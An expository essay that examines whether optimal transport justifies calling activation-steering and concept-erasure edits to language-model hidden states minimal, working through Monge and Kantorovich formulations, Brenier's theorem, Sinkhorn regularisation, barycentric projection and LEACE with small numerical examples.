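# Does optimal transport justify calling an edit to a model's representations minimal?

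## Editing hidden states, and the argument that transport makes the edit minimal

Activation steering changes a neural network's output by altering the numbers it computes while running, without changing its trained weights. Researchers use it mostly on large language models, for instance to make their text less toxic or more truthful. Since 2024, several groups have built steering methods on optimal transport, the mathematics of moving one distribution onto another at the least total cost. Some have presented the resulting edits as the smallest that achieve the intended effect. Judging that claim requires knowing what such an edit acts on and what it would mean for an edit to be minimal.

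### Two clouds of hidden states

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes it through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, typically a list of a few thousand numbers. This vector is called the hidden state, though many papers call it an "activation" or "representation". Each layer computes its hidden states from those of the previous layer, and the model uses the final hidden states to compute a probability for every possible next token. Editing a hidden state at a middle layer can therefore change the text the model generates.

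Editing a property of the text requires knowing how that property shows up in the hidden states. *Representation Surgery* (Singh, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2024) defines a concept as a function that labels every string 0 or 1, such as non-toxic or toxic. Running a set of toxic texts through the model and recording the hidden states at one layer produces a cloud of points in a space of several thousand dimensions, and a set of non-toxic texts produces another. If the aim is to make the model less toxic, the toxic cloud is a sample from the source distribution and the non-toxic cloud is a sample from the target distribution. Each cloud has a mean and a covariance matrix, which records how far the cloud spreads in each direction.

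A text has one hidden state per token at each layer, so researchers must also decide what counts as a point. *Controlling Language and Diffusion Models by Transporting Activations* (Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues, 2024) averages the hidden states over the tokens of each sentence and uses hundreds of sentences. Other researchers use only the last token's hidden state, or treat each token's hidden state as a separate point.

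The two sets are usually unpaired, meaning that no toxic text comes with a non-toxic version of itself. *LinEAS*, by Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, lists a low need for "unpaired data" among the things a good steering method should offer. An earlier version of that paper, *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation* (2025), used just 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences from Jigsaw, a collection of online comments. Some applications do have pairs. To control the style of generated images, Apple researchers added words such as "anime" or "cyberpunk" to ordinary picture captions, so that every plain prompt had a styled counterpart, according to Apple's plain-language page on transporting activations. There is no such recipe for toxicity, because a polite version of an insult would have to keep its topic, its claim and perhaps its anger, and different editors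 would write different versions.

Unpaired data show the location and shape of each cloud, but not which non-toxic state corresponds to a given toxic one. Any method that sends individual states to individual destinations must get that correspondence from another source.

### Steering and erasure

The simplest form of steering uses only the two means. Write $m_S$ for the average source state and $m_T$ for the average target state. The difference of means is $\Delta = m_T - m_S$, and steering replaces each hidden state $h$ with

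$$h + \alpha\Delta,$$

where the number $\alpha$ sets the strength. Makarov (2026), in *One Vector or Many?*, notes the obvious limitation: the vector pushes every token the same way, whether or not that token carries the concept.

Concept erasure instead aims to alter hidden states so that a class of predictors, usually linear ones, can no longer predict from them whether the concept is present. Suppose that along the direction of $\Delta$ the toxic states average +2 and the non-toxic states −2, with equally many of each. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ adds −4, which moves the toxic average to −2, the original non-toxic average. If the vector is added to every state, the non-toxic average also moves, to −6. Erasure in its simplest form deletes the component along that direction, so both classes end up at 0 and a linear classifier does no better than one that always gives the same answer. *MidSteer*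 (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) also describes a switch, which subtracts the component twice, so +2 becomes −2 and −2 becomes +2.

Erasure suits cases where a model's prediction shouldn't depend on some attribute, such as a person's gender when it predicts their profession. For toxicity, Singh and colleagues point out that erasure might even make the model write toxic text more often, because it removes the distinction between toxic and non-toxic text without moving the model's representations toward the non-toxic side.

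### Three meanings of "minimal"

Removing toxicity would be easy if the edit didn't have to preserve anything else. For erasure, Singh and colleagues mention the extreme case of sending every hidden state to zero, which prevents any classifier from recovering the concept but also destroys all other information. For steering, a less obvious solution is just as useless: replacing the hidden state of each toxic text with that of a randomly drawn non-toxic text. The edited states then have exactly the target distribution, but the edit may also change what a text is about, for example from parking fines to cooking.

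Damage to a model can also look like success in an evaluation. When Rodríguez and colleagues tested LinEAS, they discounted the toxicity scores of two competing methods because those methods had degraded the models too badly, and even random sentences would score as non-toxic. Milder damage is common. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) added a steering vector to Google's Gemma-2-9B-IT. At a strength that succeeded 30 to 40% of the time, performance on other tasks dropped by 10 to 20%.

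The edit should change the concept without affecting the topic, the grammar or the model's ability to do arithmetic. Papers call such an edit minimal, but they measure minimality in at least three ways.

One meaning of "minimal" is least displacement. Among the edits $f$ that reach the goal, the minimal one has the smallest $\mathbb{E}\|f(h)-h\|^2$, the average squared distance between a hidden state and its edited version. Singh and colleagues use this measure, as does most work on optimal transport. It is practical because computing it requires only the vectors, and in some cases a formula gives the best edit directly.

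A researcher may instead care about how much information the edit removes about the text apart from the concept. Nguyen and colleagues treat every other feature as a direction $f$ in the space of hidden states and define the collateral damage of moving $h$ to $x$ as $\mathbb{E}[(f^\top(x-h))^2]$, the average squared change along those directions. Across six benchmarks, the accuracy of the steered model Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct fell as their estimate of this damage rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Some erasure methods protect one chosen piece of information. For example, SPLINCE, which *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) examines, preserves the covariance between the hidden states and the label of the user's task.

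An edit can also be minimal in how little it changes the model's behaviour. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (Entesari, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how far the model's token probabilities move, rather than how far the vector moves. Its method raises a reward while penalising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the steered model and the original, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.

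How far an edit moves hidden states doesn't determine how much information it removes. Adding the same large vector to every hidden state produces a large displacement but removes no information, because subtracting the vector restores every state. In contrast, if a coordinate with a variance of 0.01 is the only one that encodes whether a sentence contains a negation, setting it to its average removes that information with a mean squared displacement of 0.01.

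How far an edit moves a hidden state is also only loosely related to how much it changes the model's behaviour. Entesari and colleagues edit the hidden state just before the model turns it into token probabilities. A vector that raised every token's score by the same amount there would change no probability, however long it was. They prove that, for a given stretch of preceding text, the KL divergence of the next token's probabilities is at most a constant times the squared length of the added vector. A short enough edit is therefore safe there, but a long one may be safe too, and one of two equally long edits may do far more harm than the other. Distance can also be a poor guide to behaviour earlier in the network. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (Shih, Winnicki and Darve, 2026) studied two models and found that the steering vectors that worked were 77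 and 26 times as long as the median natural change from a source state to a target state, while vectors of natural length did very little.

Researchers often infer directly from an edit's small displacement that it preserves information or ability. In *LEACE*, a paper on erasure, Belrose and colleagues (2023) want a small edit "so that useful information contained in X is maximally preserved", and measure its size by squared distance. Gaintseva and colleagues infer that preserving unrelated information means perturbing the vector as little as possible. *Kernelized Activation Steering* (2026) includes an optional penalty on distance from the original state, to avoid disrupting unrelated capabilities. This is a sensible rule of thumb, since an edit of length zero does no harm and a tiny one rarely does much. For edits large enough to change what a model writes, it is an empirical assumption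 about how that model stores and uses information.

### The argument from transport

Researchers use optimal transport to choose among the edits that work. Abdullaev, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Heterogeneity-aware Representation Steering*, call it "a principled way to define the 'least disruptive' transformation" that aligns two distributions of hidden states. Apple also claims that a transported activation "will comply with the target distribution", which limits side effects in the rest of the model. Singh and colleagues are more cautious and present transport as one natural way among many to define a minimal change.

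Spelled out, the reasoning needs four premises:

1. An edit should make the source states distributed like the target states.
2. Among the edits that do so, the right one moves the states least.
3. "Least" means the least average squared Euclidean distance.
4. A map fitted on samples gives that edit for new states.

If all four premises hold, the fitted transport map is the minimal edit. The argument would also cover plain steering when both clouds of states are Gaussian with the same covariance, because the optimal map then simply adds the difference of means, as Abdullaev and colleagues note. But the conclusion is only about displacement, since premises 2 and 3 define the right edit by how far it moves the states. Anyone who wants a broader conclusion has to defend those two premises in terms of content or abilities, and the mathematics of transport doesn't provide that defence.

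The argument for premise 1 is that a network's later layers learned to work with the kinds of hidden state that occurred in training. Rodríguez and colleagues argue that a constant shift can move states outside that range, where models are brittle. A state that resembles a real non-toxic state should therefore be safer to compute with. This assumes that the two sets of texts differ in the concept and little else, and Apple's researchers try to build their sets of image prompts that way. If the toxic comments are mostly about politics and the non-toxic ones mostly about cooking, matching the distributions perfectly changes the subject as well as the tone. The argument also assumes that a target-like state produces target-like behaviour. Shih and colleagues replaced the state at one layer with the natural target state and got less than 2% of the gain they got from carrying the replacement through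 all the remaining layers. They had selected their two settings, so the result shows that such failures happen, but not how often.

Premise 2 is needed because more than one edit can match the distributions, as in the example of the parking rant that became a recipe. *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering* (2026) also notes that the two endpoint distributions don't determine the movement between them, but it uses a different rule to choose one. It selects the random movement closest, in KL divergence, to a reference process chosen beforehand. The rule of moving each state as little as possible is used in the hope that a nearby target state will have similar content. Paired texts would allow a direct check of this, but the usual data don't include them.

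Squared Euclidean distance, the subject of premise 3, gives a step of a given length the same weight in every direction. Nguyen and colleagues object to this and give more weight to steps in directions where ordinary hidden states are large. Entesari and colleagues also object, but they give more weight to directions to which the token probabilities are sensitive. Either weighting can change which edit is minimal.

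As for premise 4, the theorems about optimal maps concern whole distributions, but a steering method fits its map on a few hundred sentences. Rodríguez and colleagues describe a map fitted on so few as a rough approximation of the true one. When they use it to suppress a concept, they leave values outside the observed range unchanged. Their map also only stretches and shifts each coordinate separately, because a full map would need far too much data. *SAKE* (2025), a method for editing a model's factual knowledge, likewise fits a linear map and applies it to the last hidden state of each new prompt. Sometimes a map is fitted on one kind of object and applied to another. Makarov reports that the released code of Abdullaev and colleagues, at its default settings for toxicity, fits the map on averages over whole texts and then uses it to edit the hidden states of single tokens.

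## Maps and couplings: the Monge and Kantorovich problems

Under Premises 1 and 2, the edit should give the source states the target distribution while moving them as little as possible. Gaspard Monge posed the same problem for piles of earth in 1781, looking for a fixed rule that sends everything at one place to a single destination. In 1942, Leonid Kantorovich relaxed the problem by allowing the contents of one place to be split among several destinations. For hidden states, the choice between these versions can determine whether a solution exists. Some steering methods solve Kantorovich's version and then convert the solution into a fixed rule, which changes what the edit achieves.

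### Monge's problem

Write $\mu$ for the source distribution and $\nu$ for the target distribution. Suppose a rule $T$ replaces each hidden state $x$ with $T(x)$. If the original states follow $\mu$, the edited states follow a new distribution, called the pushforward of $\mu$ by $T$ and written $T_\sharp\mu$. The probability it gives to a region $B$ is the probability that an original state is one that $T$ sends into $B$:

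$$T_\sharp\mu(B) = \mu(\{x : T(x) \in B\}).$$

For a finite cloud, this means each point moves and keeps its weight, and the weights add up when points land on the same spot. The rule $T$ is a transport map from $\mu$ to $\nu$ if $T_\sharp\mu = \nu$, which is the exact form of premise 1.

Two distributions with densities have infinitely many transport maps between them, as De Lara and Ganassali (2025), in *What is a good matching of probability measures?*, point out. Monge's problem is to find the one with the lowest average cost:

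$$\min_{T:\,T_\sharp\mu=\nu} \int c(x, T(x))\, d\mu(x).$$

Here $c(x,y)$ is the ground cost, the penalty for moving a state from $x$ to $y$. Monge used the distance itself, whereas most work on hidden states uses its square. A solution to Monge's problem is a function, so when it is applied as an edit, the same hidden state always produces the same edited state.

### When no map exists

In a simple example, hidden states have only two coordinates. The first records how toxic a comment is, and the second records whether it agrees (positive) or disagrees (negative) with the post it answers. The only source state is at $(5, 0)$, and the two target states are at $(0, 3)$ and $(0, -3)$, each with half the weight. A map must send the source state to one place, so at least one target state receives nothing, and no transport map exists whatever the cost function.

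A map can't divide the weight at a source state, so no transport map exists if one source state carries more weight than any target state. This can happen in a language model that reads from left to right. The hidden state at a token depends only on the text up to that token, so all comments that open with "You" have the same hidden state at that token. If a researcher treats each token as a point, and this state makes up 3% of the source points while no state makes up more than 2% of the target points, there is no transport map.

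Unequal sample sizes can also rule out a map. With three toxic texts and two non-toxic ones, each source point weighs 1/3 and each target point must receive 1/2, which is not a sum of thirds. A map from two points to three is also impossible, because it sends each source point to only one target. For distinct points of equal weight, a map from $n$ points to $m$ points exists exactly when $n$ is a multiple of $m$, so there is one from four points to two, but none from 300 toxic sentences to 200 non-toxic ones.

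### Kantorovich's relaxation

Kantorovich replaced the map with a coupling, a joint distribution $\pi$ of source and target states whose two marginals are $\mu$ and $\nu$. For finite clouds, a coupling is a table. Each entry gives the weight that goes from one source state to one target state, the rows add up to the source weights, and the columns add up to the target weights. The three toxic texts and two non-toxic texts have this coupling, among others:

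| | Target 1 | Target 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Source 2 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| Source 3 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Total | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 |

Kantorovich's problem is to find the coupling with the lowest average cost:

$$\min_{\pi \in \Pi(\mu,\nu)} \int c(x,y)\, d\pi(x,y),$$

where $\Pi(\mu,\nu)$ is the set of all couplings. As an edit, a coupling is a rule that may involve chance. In the table, sources 1 and 3 have fixed destinations, but a coin toss decides where source 2 goes.

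Every transport map is also a coupling, so the minimum cost over couplings is never higher than the minimum over maps. Unlike a map, a coupling always exists, because pairing source and target states independently at random gives one. This is the random replacement dismissed as useless in the previous section. For finite clouds, the cost and the constraints are linear in the table's entries, so finding the best coupling is a linear program. If the cost is symmetric, reading the optimal table by columns instead of rows gives the best coupling in the opposite direction, from non-toxic to toxic.

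### When the best coupling is a map

Splitting becomes unnecessary if the source distribution is spread out smoothly enough. The result that usually carries Brenier's name, in the form that Peyré and Cuturi's textbook *Computational Optimal Transport* (2018) gives, makes three assumptions. The ground cost is the squared Euclidean distance. The source distribution has a density, which means that it spreads its probability over a volume. Both distributions have finite second moments, meaning that the average squared length of a state is finite. Kantorovich's problem then has exactly one solution, and that solution is a map. The map is the gradient of a convex function:

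$$T(x) = \nabla\varphi(x).$$

The target needs no density and may be a finite cloud. The uniqueness ignores sets of states that have probability zero.

In *Existence and Uniqueness of Monotone Measure-Preserving Maps*, McCann (1995) proved, assuming only that the source distribution $\mu$ has a density, that exactly one gradient of a convex function carries $\mu$ to $\nu$, even if the second moments are infinite. In that case the average cost may be infinite for every map, so calling this one cost-minimizing would have no meaning.

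The reason for the convex function is visible in the formula for the squared distance:

$$\|x-y\|^2 = \|x\|^2 + \|y\|^2 - 2\langle x, y\rangle.$$

The two distributions fix the averages of $\|x\|^2$ and $\|y\|^2$, however the states are paired. Minimising the cost therefore amounts to maximising the average inner product $\langle x,y\rangle$. At the optimum, no group of source states could exchange destinations and lower their total cost. De Lara and Ganassali call a map with this property cyclically monotone, and a theorem of Rockafellar identifies such maps with gradients of convex functions. For any two states, the property implies

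$$\langle x - x',\, T(x) - T(x')\rangle \ge 0,$$

so the line from one edited state to the other never points backwards relative to the original line.

Brenier's *Polar Factorization and Monotone Rearrangement of Vector-Valued Functions* reaches the convex gradient by a different route. It shows that, under technical conditions, a vector-valued function is a volume-preserving rearrangement followed by the gradient of a convex function. If the source distribution is uniform on a bounded region, any transport map is therefore a shuffle of the source states followed by the optimal map, and the optimal map itself is the case with no shuffle.

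Together, the theorems of Brenier and McCann let us test whether a map is optimal without comparing it with other maps. Under Brenier's conditions, a map is optimal if and only if it produces the target distribution and is the gradient of a convex function. *Transport-based Counterfactual Models* (De Lara, González-Sanz and colleagues, 2021) states this result as a lemma.

The test also shows that an edit can be optimal without producing the target distribution. Adding a fixed vector $b$ to every state is the gradient of the convex function $\tfrac12\|x\|^2 + \langle b,x\rangle$. Plain steering therefore always has the smallest mean squared displacement of any map that takes the source cloud to the same final distribution. So does any rule that stretches each coordinate by a positive factor and then shifts it. A defence of such an edit has to show that the final distribution is the target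 distribution. For two Gaussians, a closed formula gives a linear map that reaches the target exactly.

Hidden states do not strictly satisfy the theorem's conditions. A model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum text length can compute only finitely many hidden states at a layer, so their distribution has finite second moments but no density. The theorem therefore applies only to a smooth idealisation of that distribution, and even the idealisation may fail the density condition. According to *Steering by Influence* (2026), Rodríguez and colleagues edit Google's Gemma models just after normalisation layers. Such a layer rescales every vector to nearly the same length and then weights its coordinates, so its outputs lie very close to the surface of an ellipsoid, which has no volume. *Computational Optimal Transport* notes that the density condition can be weakened, but even the weaker condition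 rules out a source that puts weight on such a surface.

### Sorting in one dimension

On a line, the optimal map has an explicit form. Let $F_\mu(x)$ be the share of the source distribution at or below $x$, and define $F_\nu$ in the same way for the target. If no single source value carries positive probability, the map is

$$T(x) = F_\nu^{-1}(F_\mu(x)).$$

In one dimension, the optimal map sends each percentile of the source to the same percentile of the target. For two samples of equal size, it pairs the smallest value with the smallest, the second smallest with the second smallest, and so on. This minimizes the total squared distance because, for any two source values $a<b$ and target values $c<d$, pairing $a$ with $d$ and $b$ with $c$ instead of keeping them in order increases the total by $2(b-a)(d-c)$.

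Suppose the toxic texts have the values 1, 2 and 6 on some coordinate, and the non-toxic texts have −4, 0 and 1. Pairing the values in sorted order sends 1 to −4, 2 to 0 and 6 to 1. The squared moves are 25, 4 and 25, which average 18. This edit moves the first state by 5 even though its value, 1, already occurs among the non-toxic texts. Leaving it in place would force the other two to go to −4 and 0, and the average squared move would be at least 24. Transport minimises the average over all states, so it may move an individual state much further than is necessary to reach a value found among the non-toxic texts.

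The difference of means instead subtracts 4 from every value, producing −3, −2 and 2. Its average cost is only 16, but none of the results is a value from the non-toxic texts. In general, the optimal squared cost equals the squared distance between the two means plus the cost of matching the two distributions after centring both at zero. Here that is $16 + 2 = 18$. Plain steering incurs only the first term because it matches only the means.

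Rodríguez and colleagues apply this construction to each coordinate separately. According to *Steering by Influence*, they sort the coordinate's source and target values and fit a straight line to the sorted pairs, though the line usually can't pass through all of them. In the example, the least-squares line sends 1, 2 and 6 to about −2.6, −1.8 and 1.4, so the match is approximate even on this single coordinate.

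### Finite samples and entropic regularisation

Researchers have only samples from $\mu$ and $\nu$. A sample is a finite set of points with no density, so Brenier's theorem doesn't apply to it, even if $\mu$ and $\nu$ are smooth. In practice, researchers solve Kantorovich's problem on the table of sample weights.

When the two samples have equal sizes and equal weights, at least one optimal coupling doesn't split any point's weight. This is because the possible couplings form a polytope, a many-sided solid in a high-dimensional space, whose corners are the one-to-one matchings, and a linear cost always reaches its minimum at a corner. With 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, the optimal coupling can therefore be a matching, though it gives destinations only for those 32 toxic sentences. With unequal sizes, the solution usually has to split. Splitting in the sample doesn't rule out a map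 in the population because, as De Lara and colleagues note, the sample couplings converge to the population's optimal coupling as both samples grow, if that coupling is unique.

An exact solution becomes expensive for large samples. De Lara and colleagues give the typical number of operations as proportional to $(n+m)\,nm\,\log(n+m)$. For two sets of 50,000 tokens, this is on the order of $10^{15}$, and the table has 2.5 billion entries. Cuturi (2013), in *Sinkhorn Distances*, proposed a smoothed version of the problem:

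$$\min_{P} \sum_{i,j} P_{ij}C_{ij} - \varepsilon H(P), \qquad H(P) = -\sum_{i,j} P_{ij}\log P_{ij},$$

where $C_{ij}$ is the cost of moving source state $i$ to target state $j$. The entropy $H(P)$ is larger when the table spreads its weight more evenly, and $\varepsilon$ sets how much that counts. The solution has the form $P_{ij} = u_i\, e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}\, v_j$. To find it, an algorithm starts with the numbers $e^{-C_{ij}/\varepsilon}$, rescales the rows to the correct totals, does the same for the columns, and repeats until both are right. Cuturi found this several orders of magnitude faster than the usual transport solvers.

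Smoothing speeds up the computation but blurs the coupling. Every entry of the smoothed table is positive, so every source state sends some weight to every target state. The table approaches an optimal coupling as $\varepsilon$ shrinks to zero and the independent coupling as $\varepsilon$ grows.

If the source states are at 0 and 4 and the target states are at 1 and 5, the exact solution sends 0 to 1 and 4 to 5. With $\varepsilon = 4$, each source state sends 98% of its weight to its matched target, but with $\varepsilon = 16$ it sends only 73%.

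Whether $\varepsilon$ counts as large depends on the costs, but the common-sense rule of setting it to the median cost can blur the coupling more as the two clouds move apart. According to Makarov, the code released by Abdullaev and colleagues has a setting that applies this rule. In the example, the median is 5, and with $\varepsilon = 5$ each state sends 96% of its weight to its partner. Moving both target states by 10 along a second coordinate raises every cost by 100. This doesn't change which pairing is better, and for a fixed $\varepsilon$ the table stays the same. But the median is now 105, and with $\varepsilon = 105$ the share drops to 54%, close to an even split.

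### Averaging the partners

To edit a hidden state, a program needs one vector, and a coupling may offer several. The usual solution is barycentric projection, which sends each source state to the weighted average of its partners:

$$\hat T(x) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[Y \mid X = x].$$

Abdullaev and colleagues justify this as the fixed rule that comes closest, in average squared distance, to the coupling's random destination.

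In the example with the two stances, the partners of $(5,0)$ are $(0,3)$ and $(0,-3)$, and their average is $(0,0)$. This point has the right toxicity coordinate, but it is not a target state, because every non-toxic comment in the example takes one of the two stances and $(0,0)$ represents neither. The projected edit has a squared displacement of 25, compared with 34 for a move to either target state. Comparing edits by displacement alone would therefore favor the projected edit, even though it does not reach a target state.

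Blur causes the same failure even when an exact map exists. With $\varepsilon = 16$, the projection sends 0 to 2.08 and 4 to 3.92, although the target states are 1 and 5. The standard deviation of the edited states is 0.92 instead of 2. With a very large $\varepsilon$, both states end up at 3, the target mean.

The law of total variance gives the size of the loss in general:

$$\mathrm{Cov}(Y) = \mathrm{Cov}(\hat T(X)) + \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Cov}(Y\mid X)].$$

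The projected states have the same mean as the target, but their covariance is smaller than the target's by the average spread among each source state's partners. The difference is zero only if every source state has a single partner, in which case the coupling was already a map. Seguy, Damodaran and colleagues (2017) also note in *Large-Scale Optimal Transport and Mapping Estimation* that the projected states otherwise match the target only approximately. They add that, for squared Euclidean cost, the projection is still an optimal map from the source to the distribution it produces. The projection therefore achieves the least displacement to that distribution, rather than to the target.

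Makarov proves a related identity for maps built on clusters of hidden states, where each source cluster's centre moves to the average of its partners' centres. For any coupling, the average displacement, weighted by cluster size, exactly equals the difference of means. A correct average shift is therefore no evidence of a good matching, since even the independent coupling produces it. The blur from regularisation can also damage the model's output. Makarov fitted a map with 32 clusters on single tokens, using a weakly regularised coupling. When only the regularisation was changed, to the stronger setting in the released code, steering at three times the computed shift destroyed the model's text.

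Large samples and weak regularisation reduce the problem. Seguy and colleagues prove that, if the source has a density and $\varepsilon$ shrinks fast enough as the samples grow, the projection converges to the optimal map and the edited states converge to the target distribution. For a fixed sample, sending each state to the target state that has the most weight in its coupling would produce only real target states, but would give some of them too much weight and others too little. Drawing the target state at random, with the coupling's probabilities, reproduces the sampled target distribution exactly.

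### Which formulation an edit needs

The practical argument for a map is that a developer who investigates a bad output can run the same text again and get the same edit. A random edit adds variation on top of the model's own sampling of words. Storing the random seed would make the edit repeatable, but it's harder to decide how the random draws for different tokens should be related. Steering usually edits many tokens in a text, and a coupling fitted on single states doesn't specify this relation. Independent draws could push one token towards agreement and the next towards disagreement.

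Couplings can exist where maps do not, since maps may not exist for variables without densities. De Lara and colleagues, who use transport to answer questions such as what a person's data would have been had their sex been different, consider this the most important reason to allow random couplings. They also see a conceptual advantage in allowing one case to have several plausible counterparts, each with its own probability. Toxicity seems to fit this description, since different editors would rewrite the same insult differently.

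However, a split in a coupling doesn't always mean real ambiguity. Source 2 in the table has two partners only because three doesn't divide evenly into two, and the 73% in the later example depends on the choice of $\varepsilon$. A map doesn't show that the right counterpart is clear, either. If we replace the single source state at $(5,0)$ with a small, smooth, symmetrical cloud around that point, Brenier's theorem guarantees a unique optimal map, which sends the upper half to $(0,3)$ and the lower half to $(0,-3)$. Two almost identical comments can then end up with opposite stances, and nothing in the map indicates that the choice was nearly arbitrary.

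For most steering, it makes sense to end with a map and use a coupling only to compute it. But researchers who average each state's partners in the coupling and still claim that the edited states follow the target distribution should report how much spread the averaging removed, relative to the target's covariance. If the loss is close to zero, the claim is roughly right. If it is large, they can draw destinations at random from the coupling instead, or claim only that the edited states have the right mean.

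## What the edited states must satisfy: a classifier's verdict, equal means, equal covariances or the whole distribution

Under premise 1, an edit should give the source states the whole target distribution. Researchers often require only that a classifier label each edited state non-toxic, that the edited states have the target mean, or that they have the target mean and covariance. Each requirement has its own smallest edit, so calling an edit "minimal" means little without specifying the requirement. Anyone defending transport also has to explain why the weaker requirements, which often allow smaller edits, are not enough.

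### A condition on each state

Suppose every edited state must lie in an allowed region, such as the states a classifier labels non-toxic. Liu, Fatemi and Sra (2026), in *Transporting the Past*, prove that the smallest edit then moves each state to the nearest allowed point. Their theorem concerns the noise variables of causal models, but the reasoning works for any vectors, because no state can reach the region by moving less than its distance from the region. The region must include its boundary, because otherwise a state outside it may have no nearest allowed point.

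A linear classifier gives a hidden state the score $w^\top h + b$ and labels it non-toxic if the score is at least zero. The least edit leaves those states alone and moves the others straight to the boundary:

$$f(h) = h + \frac{\max(0,\, -(w^\top h + b))}{\|w\|^2}\, w.$$

Suppose a single coordinate is normally distributed with variance 1 in both classes, with mean 0 among toxic texts and mean 3 among non-toxic ones. If the classes are equally large, the best classifier has its threshold at 1.5. Projection raises every toxic state below 1.5 to 1.5, with an average squared displacement of about 3.23. The optimal transport map adds 3 to every toxic state, so its average squared displacement is 9.

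Projection moves the states much less, but it puts 93% of the toxic states on the boundary, where the classifier's score favors neither class. The edited states have a mean of 1.53 and a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 3 and 1 for the non-toxic states. Some non-toxic texts also produce values near 1.5, so a single edited state there is unremarkable, but the edited states as a group are distributed very differently from the non-toxic ones.

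How far projection moves the states depends on the probability the classifier must assign. If it must give every edited state a 99% probability of being non-toxic, the threshold rises from 1.5 to 3.03 and the average squared distance rises to 10.2, which is more than under transport. Transport leaves 7% of the toxic states below 1.5, because 7% of real non-toxic states are also below it. An edit can therefore match the distribution without getting the right verdict on every state, or the reverse.

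A condition on each state can also specify what the edit should preserve. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) defines the ideal erasure of a concept as one that changes the model's answer for every input the model had assigned to the concept and keeps its answers for all other inputs the same. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) proposes editing image embeddings to remove their components along the erased concepts' vectors while keeping those along the other concepts' vectors.

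A clause that protects another concept makes the edit longer. Suppose the erased concept has the direction $(1, 0)$ and a concept worth keeping has the direction $(0.6, 0.8)$. The smallest edit that only erases sends the state $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$, a squared displacement of 1, but also reduces the component along the second concept from 0.6 to 0. The smallest edit that also keeps the second concept sends $(1, 0)$ to $(0, 0.75)$, which leaves that component at 0.6 but has a squared displacement of about 1.56. If researchers know what they want to keep, they can write it into the requirement instead of hoping that a short edit will preserve it.

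### Equal means

An edit that hides an attribute from one classifier may not hide it from another. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) notes that researchers commonly judge erasure by whether a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the hidden states, can still recover the attribute after the edit. Because the probe can be trained on the edited states, it may recover the attribute even if the edit moved those states to an earlier classifier's boundary. *MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) describes an earlier method, IGBP, that repeatedly trains a new nonlinear probe and moves the states towards its boundary.

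Linear probes don't require a loop. *LEACE* proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if and only if all classes have the same mean. Equal means are sufficient because of Jensen's inequality, which says that the average of a convex function is at least the function's value at the average. If the training loss is convex, replacing every state with the mean of its class can't increase a linear predictor's average loss. When the class means are equal, this replacement makes all states identical, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess.

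The convexity condition matters because accuracy isn't a convex loss. Suppose all toxic states are at 0, while 90% of the non-toxic ones are at −1 and 10% are at 9. Both means are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But if the classes are equally large, a threshold at −0.5 classifies 95% of the states correctly.

Many edits equalise the means. LEACE is the one with the least average squared displacement among affine edits, which multiply the state by a matrix and add a vector, when the same edit applies to every state regardless of its class. The formula is

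$$r(h) = h - W^{+} P\, W\,(h - m), \qquad W = (\Sigma^{1/2})^{+},$$

where $m$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of all states together, and the superscript $+$ denotes a pseudoinverse, which works like an inverse but also exists when some directions have no variance. The matrix $W$ rescales the cloud so that it spreads equally in all directions. In this rescaled space, $P$ picks out the component that is correlated with the concept. The formula then undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result. With two classes and an invertible $\Sigma$, it reduces to

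$$r(h) = h - \frac{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}(h-m)}{\Delta^\top \Sigma^{-1}\Delta}\,\Delta.$$

LEACE therefore moves every state along the difference of means $\Delta$, by an amount that also depends on the other coordinates. Suppose the first coordinate tracks insults, with a mean of 1 for toxic texts and −1 for non-toxic ones, and the second tracks emotional intensity, with a mean of 0 for both. Over all texts, the coordinates have variances of 4 and 1 and a covariance of 1. LEACE replaces the insult coordinate with the value that a linear regression predicts from intensity, so $(x_1, x_2)$ becomes $(x_2, x_2)$. The average squared displacement is 3. Setting the insult coordinate to zero would raise it to 4, because that also deletes the part that intensity predicts. Singh and colleagues print the formula with $\Sigma^{1/2}$ in place of $W$. Their version would still equalise the means, but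 the average squared displacement in this example would be about 4.6.

A program that knows each state's class can do better. In a blog post on a variant called Oracle LEACE, the research group EleutherAI shows that the least edit then moves each class towards the other along $\Delta$. If the classes are equally large, each moves half the distance. Steering adds the restriction that only the source states may move. These edits all give the two classes the same mean, but they cost different amounts in the example:

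| Edit | Needs each state's class? | Average squared displacement over both classes |
|---|---|---|
| Move each class halfway | Yes | 1 |
| Move only the toxic class | Yes | 2 |
| LEACE | No | 3 |
| Set the insult coordinate to zero | No | 4 |

So even "equal means" is an incomplete requirement. A researcher must also specify which states may move and what the program knows about them.

For steering, the least edit adds the difference of means to every source state. Singh and colleagues prove this for affine edits, but Jensen's inequality gives a shorter proof that covers all edits. If the edited source states have the mean $m_T$, then

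$$\mathbb{E}\|f(h)-h\|^2 \;\ge\; \big\|\mathbb{E}[f(h)-h]\big\|^2 = \|m_T-m_S\|^2,$$

with equality only if $f(h) - h$ is the same for practically every source state. The proof works for any distance that comes from an inner product, and *LEACE* establishes the same independence for its own edit, so with equal means as the requirement, the choice among these distances doesn't matter.

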